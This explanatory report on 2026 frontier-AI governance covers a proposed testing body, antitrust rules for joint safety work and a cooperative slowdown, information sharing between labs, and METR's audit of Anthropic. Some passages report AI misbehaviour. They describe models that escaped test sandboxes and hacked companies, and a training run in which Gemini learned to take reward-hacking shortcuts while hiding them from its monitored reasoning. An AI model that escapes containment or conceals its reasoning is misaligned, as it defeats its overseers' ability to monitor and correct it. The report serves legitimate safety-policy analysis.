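In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to test the most advanced models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the government oversees it.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an AI version that would choose a set of capability tests and count any model that crossed certain thresholds as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass it before being offered in the United States, including foreign and downloadable ones. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

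The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories and get most of its money from industry. Developers would help write the first tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly supported the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted someone outside the companies to test frontier models before release. But Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral.

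### From federal oversight to self-regulation

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing.

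Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports did not explain what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

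The plan had also lost the government oversight that Hassabis wanted. The companies had first sought a body under federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. FINRA can discipline brokers partly because it has government backing. Without that backing, the new body would depend on the companies' willingness to obey an organisation they fund.

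As of early December 2026, the Standards Authority does not appear to have launched. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Hassabis planned to spend more time on policy. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, he backed a separate set of principles on responsible AI, which are not meant to shape future regulation.

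The White House accord of September covers some of the same issues. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The accord could give the new body a practical purpose, since somebody has to decide which auditors are competent, but the companies may decide that the accord is enough.

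### Why an approval test is not research

A body that decides whether a model may go on sale needs a test with a fixed pass mark, and must treat every company alike. Researchers need more freedom, so that they can abandon a test that isn't working or follow up a strange answer they hadn't planned to study. Anthropic could report that its software had confused OpenAI's models and still learn something from the conversations. If the same fault had kept a model off the market, OpenAI would have had good reason to object.

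Approval and joint research also give developers different incentives. A developer seeking approval wants its model to pass, so it has a reason to keep its doubts to itself, whereas in joint research it can gain from revealing a weakness because its partners may know how to fix it. If the same body handles both, companies may become as cautious in the research as they are in the approval process.

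Approving a test still requires research to show that it measures a real danger. The drug companies and the FDA spent years checking kidney markers before the agency accepted them for a stated purpose. Hassabis's plan has a similar sequence, with a voluntary period before the tests become compulsory. But he wrote that compulsion "could quickly follow", and his tests would need frequent updates, perhaps every three months at first. That would leave much less time to find faults in the tests.

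A standards body could pay for this research and share what it learned with all its members. The published plans do not specify whether a company would learn of weaknesses that testers found in a competitor's model. If the testers told only that model's developer, this arrangement would have the same main limitation as the American and British government tests.

### Cohere's objection

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. In June he had warned governments that they faced a choice between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom" (Gomez 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*).

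The concern is reasonable, although Cohere competes with these companies and has its own interest in the outcome. If a full review cost $20 million, it would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 10 per cent at one with sales of $200 million. Large companies could support demanding tests partly because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them. They could also choose tests that suit the way their own models work.

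Hassabis's plan addresses some of these concerns. It exempts models below the threshold, allows any organisation that reaches the threshold to become a recognised frontier developer, and puts independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. TechCentral reported that the independent members would form a majority. These protections would help, although a growing company would still face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. It is unclear whether the three companies have kept these protections in the version without government oversight.

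Supporters also have a strong practical case. The developers have the money, computers and specialists needed for large-scale testing, and the American government's centre largely lacks them. A published procedure would be fairer than the sudden restrictions on Fable 5, although the government could still use its export powers outside that procedure. If the government won't create a regulator, the realistic alternative for now may be for each company to keep judging its own models.

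Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", TechCentral reported. He also worried that governments could use a companies-only process as an excuse to do little themselves. Independent board members and a public rulebook would address Gomez's concerns better than Wheeler's, because they would make the body fairer without giving it the power to stop a company that refused to comply.

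Testing models against a common minimum standard does not by itself make the companies a cartel, just as setting minimum standards for parts did not make the carmakers one. An agreement among rivals to slow down is different because it limits what they develop and sell. Such an agreement is what makes Gomez's accusation relevant to the request for an antitrust waiver.

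## The 2026 dispute over antitrust protection for AI safety work

American antitrust law lets competing companies do most kinds of safety research together, but it leaves little room for them to agree to hold back a product, even a dangerous one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the talks involved in slowing development. OpenAI replied that the companies could work together on safety without one. Antitrust officials were sceptical of special treatment. Four consumers sued the leading developers within a week of Amodei's proposal.

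### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement. Google would not break section 1 by delaying a model on its own initiative, even if OpenAI independently did the same.

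A few kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves, or "per se". They include fixing prices, dividing up a market and limiting output. Once a court puts an agreement in this category, the companies cannot defend it by showing they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which means weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that the choice between these tests would decide the outcome for an AI slowdown. A court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that left each company to set its own timetable.

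Customers, competitors and state governments can sue, not just federal officials. Private claimants who win can collect three times their losses.

### Existing protection for joint research

Congress reduced this risk for research ventures through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. It covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so it would cover most of the joint work AI companies have discussed.

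Companies can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes a notice that names the participants. If a court later found that the venture had cost customers $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

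Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this procedure rarely suits AI, because researchers who discover a flaw may need to call a competitor the same day, without a formal contract. The objection is fair for emergencies, but a research consortium meant to last for years could easily sign an agreement and file a notice.

Cybersecurity companies once had similar worries about warning each other of attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They meant technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, rather than prices or business plans.

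Companies still wanted more certainty, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015 gave them an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing such information. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers certain research exchanges between AI companies, but thinks Congress should say so explicitly.

Congress extended the 2015 Act past its original end date of September 2025, and as of early November 2026 it was due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not started debating its own version. A separate House proposal on AI, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), would also extend the Act through the 2035 financial year. If the Act lapses, sharing threat information will not automatically become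 illegal, but companies will lose their clearest defence.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two enforcers issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The enforcers withdrew them as outdated and did not replace them. In 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should say, and several research groups, including RAND, urged them to cover AI safety.

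Commission Regulation 2023/1066 is the European Union's exemption for joint research. Competitors qualify automatically only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, and an agreement to limit output generally loses the exemption. Leading AI companies could together exceed that share, and would then have to judge for themselves whether their project's benefits justified any restriction of competition. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observed that Europe has no authority that companies could ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wanted, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new legal questions.

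### Four ways AI companies might cooperate

A court would look at the details of each agreement, but the existing rules suggest roughly how much risk different kinds of cooperation carry in the United States:

| Cooperation | Likely legal treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Rule of reason, low risk | Agreeing not to run any other tests |
| Reporting a vulnerability | Rule of reason, low risk; possibly exempt under the 2015 Act | Adding product plans, or agreeing to boycott a supplier |
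| Jointly testing unreleased models | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Using the results to coordinate release dates |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se, high risk | Making the promise binding and punishing companies that break it |

Companies that exchange test methods can still build and sell whatever they like. The exchange may even strengthen competition, because customers can compare products more easily when developers measure safety the same way.

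A warning about a flaw is also mainly technical. If the flaw lets an attacker steal a model, the warning resembles those the 2015 Act was meant to encourage. The Act fits less well when the flaw is a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because that is not an ordinary cybersecurity threat.

According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Their greater caution about countermeasures makes legal sense, because a joint decision to refuse service to a customer could be a boycott, while a list of suspicious accounts is information.

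Testing a rival's unreleased models carries more antitrust risk than testing released ones because it reveals competitively sensitive information. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. Even so, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers prototype testing, and companies could reduce the risk by keeping the results away from the staff who plan releases.

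These three kinds of cooperation produce knowledge that each company can use as it sees fit, whereas an agreement to delay a release produces none by itself. A delay may give researchers time to investigate a danger, but they could do the same research without their employers agreeing to hold back sales. The delay may still be wise, because a finding that arrives after the release may come too late to prevent harm.

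### Why an agreed delay is hard to defend

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for pausing AI development. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. Any company whose model failed would stop work on it and tell the others, who would then pause work on similar models while researchers investigated the danger. Work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

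*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A formal agreement would make a pause more reliable but would also make it look like an illegal limit on output. In a compromise version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals from working on their own models.

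The terms that make a pause effective also increase its legal risk. Companies will trust a pause more if their rivals have made firm promises, let someone check their work and accepted a penalty for cheating. But a claimant could use each of those terms as evidence of an agreement to restrict competition.

Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

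AI companies could reply that a catastrophe caused by their models might harm millions of people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic for that reason. But the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public, so the companies would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger made their case different.

Under the decision, companies can still argue that joint testing helps them offer safer products, a benefit customers get from better competition. It is much harder to argue that customers would be better off with less competition.

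### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its staff and systems. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments would seek an international agreement that included countries such as China.

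The antitrust problem arises in the second step. According to Holland & Knight, companies might agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass particular safety tests before they develop it further. Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support, and mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote.

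People disagree about how narrow the request was. Amodei presented it as a waiver for certain safety conversations, but Miller (2026) described those conversations in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* as discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Even a waiver that covers few conversations can have large effects if those conversations determine when the most capable models reach the market.

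Two days after the essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed its talks with Anthropic and Google and said the three did not need a waiver to cooperate on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Lehane's view is convincing for test methods, warnings about flaws and the design of the proposed standards body, but much less so for limits on training or releases. Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because safety cooperation can mean either research or an agreement to slow down.

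### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, a court order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' support as acceptance. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

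The claimants still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives can support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and a company can hire outside evaluators without asking its competitors to do anything. Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together on safety, but this could mean they were discussing a standards body or test methods. The claimants would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, perhaps because the AI they paid for would otherwise have been better.

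The companies had not yet answered the main accusation in court when SpaceXAI and the claimants began to dispute who should hear it. SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the case and go to private arbitration, and on 27 October the claimants asked the judge to refuse, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious. Amodei openly asked for legal permission, and within days the claimants cited his request as evidence of guilt. Other executives who are unsure whether a safety project is legal may avoid asking in public.

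### How enforcers and critics responded

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", suggesting that the leading companies might use safety rules to keep out new competitors. But in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines, so his opposition to an exemption does not mean that he opposes guidance.

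Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought companies could cooperate on safety under existing law. He invited AI companies to bring specific concerns to the department and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, according to Mondaq. In September the department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

Two of President Biden's former antitrust enforcers were also unconvinced. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws had no exemption for AI and could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies could make safe products without coordinating. He added that the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so companies needed no exemption for it.

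These officials served under presidents of different parties, so their agreement carries some weight. But Kanter's reassurance does not help company lawyers much, because they have to know in advance which projects a court would consider legitimate.

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called the request for an exemption a "ruse". They nevertheless accepted, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), that AI safety talks could go ahead with suitable rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's wider plan would burden new companies with rules that only large ones could afford. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the market leaders.

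A company can be sincere about a danger and still benefit from the proposed response. If the four largest developers agree to delay their models by six months, none falls behind the others. Customers wait longer for better models, while each company has more time to earn money from its existing ones. A smaller competitor might use those months to catch up, unless the agreement also restricts it. Officials would therefore need to examine how an agreement affects customers and companies outside it, even if they trust the participants' motives.

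The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. It published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcers. One warned that industries had a long history of writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought guidance was safer than legislation because officials could change it more easily as the technology developed.

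One panellist also cited the *Professional Engineers* decision to argue that enforcers should not balance lost competition against safety. The panellist said that antitrust officials have no special expertise in AI risk, and that if they accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, other industries could ask them to accept other social goals. The panellist still wanted guidance, presumably so that companies would know the limits. The Chamber did not name the contributors beside their answers or say how many there were, so readers can judge the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is.

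### The Schiff and Banks bill

Congress had begun to consider an exemption before Amodei's essay. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Banks's office (2026) presented it mainly as a way for American companies to defend their technology against China. A Just Security article supports the bill, but its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors on it.

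The bill would let companies exchange information and help each other with six kinds of serious risk:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with making biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to these dangers
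- unauthorised access to a model that could lead to them or would benefit one of the four countries

It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce one of these risks. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their plan seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

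The bill's protection for exchanging information is fairly carefully drafted. Companies that receive information must use it for security and have internal controls to limit other uses, and they cannot exchange prices or costs. The bill also uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes both state and federal laws.

The safeguards on agreed delays are weaker than they first appear. Companies must notify the Justice Department, but they do not need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It also requires the government to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the leading companies had agreed to hold back their products. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says in a summary of the bill that market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill states this expressly only for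 exchanges of information. For delays, it relies on the requirement that the companies have no other significant purpose.

An earlier version gave antitrust officials more control. Representative Bob Latta proposed it in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could have gone to court if it found that the companies were unreasonably harming competition. The July bill removes the FTC from the process and does not include that standard for going to court.

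Felstead proposes stronger conditions. Congress could amend the research Act to allow limits on output that companies can show are linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Adding a time limit, a public summary and a review by antitrust officials would bring the senators' bill much closer to this proposal.

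The bill's prospects are unclear. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By early November, the Senate had still not begun debating that bill.

### Project Glasswing and the companies left out

Most of the dispute concerns agreements among the leading developers, but a safety programme can also harm competition by excluding other companies. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences against hacking. The programme could be criticised for giving those partners an unfair advantage. A software company without access might discover its security weaknesses later than a competitor, and a security firm might lose customers to a rival with access to the better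 tool.

Anthropic has a good answer to the charge, because releasing the model to everyone would also have helped attackers. Antitrust law usually lets a company choose its customers, and Anthropic could make that choice without an agreement with other AI developers. The charge would be stronger if existing partners could keep their rivals out, or if Anthropic gave access only to organisations that promised not to buy from OpenAI. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing its reasons for accepting or refusing applicants and letting those it rejects appeal.

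A joint version of the programme would be legally riskier. Just Security points out that if several companies have similar models, one unrestricted release could be enough for a Chinese developer to copy their abilities. The companies might therefore want to restrict access together, which would be more effective, but an agreement among competitors about who may buy their products could be illegal per se.

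### What government participation protects

A government can encourage a joint project without making it legal. Federal officials had encouraged American carmakers to work together on smog controls before the Justice Department sued them. A safety regulator who attends the companies' meetings can later describe what they discussed, which may help honest participants, but the regulator usually has no power to exempt them from antitrust law.

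An opinion from the antitrust enforcers is more useful. Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. These procedures often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning about a flaw but reasonable for a consortium that is still choosing its members and drafting its rules.

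Such an opinion does not bind a state attorney general or a private claimant, although a judge may find it persuasive. If the Justice Department had published guidance in August, the four consumers could still have sued in September. Only legislation can give companies reliable protection from private claims, as the 2015 Act does for cybersecurity.

Companies face the least antitrust risk when the law requires them to act. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered every developer to stop when a model reached a certain level of danger, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with its rivals. The claimants in California stressed that no agency had compelled the alleged slowdown.

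A legal requirement also has a practical advantage over an exemption because it applies to companies that would refuse to join a voluntary pause. Amodei made the same argument, calling regulating all the American frontier companies the most effective way to slow development. Congress would have to make difficult decisions about which abilities are too dangerous, who tests for them and when work can resume. Under an exemption, the companies would make those decisions in private.

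## What rival AI companies can share, and how partners can check it

American antitrust law lets AI companies exchange most safety research, but each company still has to decide how much it can reveal without harming its own interests. Its partners can't see what it has left out.

### Sorting information by what it reveals

The drug companies in eTOX graded each animal study by its sensitivity. AI companies could start with broader categories:

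| Information | Who gains | What could leak | Suitable form of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers with the same weakness, and their users | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | A quick private warning, then a public account after the repair |
| Test methods | Developers, regulators and researchers | Questions that a developer could train its model to answer | Publish the method but hide the questions |
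| Test results | Customers, and developers that want to compare themselves with rivals | A model's weak points, and what a company will soon sell | Public results for released models, private comparisons with an average for the rest |
| Training methods for safer behaviour | Every developer that adopts them | Know-how that also makes models more useful | Publish the finding but keep the training data |
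| Access to unreleased models or their internal workings | The model's owner, and testers looking for hidden faults | Unannounced abilities, or enough answers to copy them | A trusted third party under strict controls |

Incident reports are often the easiest information to justify sharing, because several companies can have the same weakness without knowing it. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reported that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped through the same flaws in test environments run by one contractor, Irregular. Irregular said it had told all the relevant developers in late July. A supplier that works for several rivals can warn them all in this way without the companies having to contact each other.

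A company can often share what it learned about training without revealing exactly how it trains its models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers reported that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seemed to come from its initial training on large amounts of data and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages seemed to matter less. A rival can use this finding to decide where to look for problems, without seeing Google's examples. The researchers warned that it might not hold for other companies' models, which is a good reason for rivals to repeat the experiment.

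Access to a model is the most sensitive thing to share because it makes distillation easier. Google detected one campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning, according to Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026). A competitor testing an unreleased model with its full reasoning visible could collect much better training data.

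### How a safety method became a product method

These categories can't be permanent, because safety research sometimes turns out to be commercially valuable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues described an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training the system.

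The method had a safety purpose, since a badly written goal can lead a system to do something its designers never wanted. It was also joint research by two rivals, OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar process for ChatGPT later that year.

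OpenAI had published the basic idea five years earlier and still reached the mass market first, probably because a successful product also needed good data, engineering and a lot of computing power. Publishing an idea therefore doesn't always mean losing the lead, though a company lawyer might see this case as a reason to share nothing. A joint programme could review its categories every year and let members hold back details that have become valuable, as long as they keep sharing findings about danger.

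Rival states have a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work on a topic could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics. Governments may also be willing to exchange incident reports. TechCentral.ie reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America wanted to work with China on a system for disclosing serious AI incidents.

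### Google's account of a training mistake

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. In October 2026 Google disclosed an experiment that showed how training can make this reasoning less informative. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts to a good score, instead of doing the task properly, had accidentally also applied to its written reasoning.

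Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

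This disclosure was useful because other developers could make the same mistake and can check their own training for it without learning how Google builds its models. Google also gave up little by disclosing it, since the experiment used a small training run that was not part of any product. Google said it avoids training its models against its monitors and urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz complained that Google's report was vague about its safeguards, apparently to protect trade secrets.

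### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, what methods they had used or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but urged organisations to move faster to newer standards that rely on different mathematics.

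Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in everyday use. In December, by contrast, publishing the methods might have helped attackers before organisations could replace the vulnerable cryptography. How sensitive a discovery is therefore depends partly on who is exposed and how quickly they can protect themselves.

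Withholding a method makes it harder to check. For an attack like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. The company could also demonstrate the attack without sharing the code by forging a signature for a new key created by an outsider, although this would reveal which algorithm was weak. This test doesn't work for a discovery that makes an attack faster but still impractical. A computer can check a mathematical proof of the improvement, but experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

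The two companies reached their results separately, which makes the announcement more credible, but they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. A drawback of telling the government first is that it may ask researchers to stop. The National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), though the companies' statement suggested that they would continue.

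### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find the dangers in each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR also saw test scores for unreleased models.

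METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One set of test scores suggested 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more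 than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protected the public rather than Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by giving a second evaluator the same access, without sending the evidence to any competitor.

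In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. METR's access revealed that the private version was less confident, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and it described a figure above two as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

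The assessment also showed why partners need more than a company's own impressions. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is far more than the doubling METR estimated for progress on the models. Individual productivity and company progress differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on such polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions.

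### Did the company share its worst results?

A partner can't tell whether a company left out results by reading its report more carefully, because the report doesn't show what is missing. Someone has to see the company's internal records. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a draft state report that drew the same lesson from tobacco and energy companies, which had tried to undermine evidence of the risks they caused. The draft argued that outside assessments could have given officials better evidence.

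Outside evaluators who work inside a company can ask why a test disappeared from a report or why a team stopped using it. But visitors depend heavily on what the company shows them. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Amodei has promised evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, which McCandlish described as separate from METR's visit. Embedded evaluators would have more chances to notice missing records, but they might become reluctant to criticise people they see every day.

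Auditors can look for omissions by sampling. Suppose a company's systems recorded 200 incidents and the company left 10 of them out of its report to partners. An auditor who checks 30 of the 200 at random has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missing incidents, and checking 60 raises the chance to about 97 per cent. The auditor must choose from the original system records, because a list the company prepared for the audit could omit the same incidents.

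The company could also register each safety test before running it. An auditor would then compare the register with the computing logs, which record what ran. Staff could still run an unofficial test on another system, so the auditor would need access to more than one department's logs.

### Did it test the model it sells?

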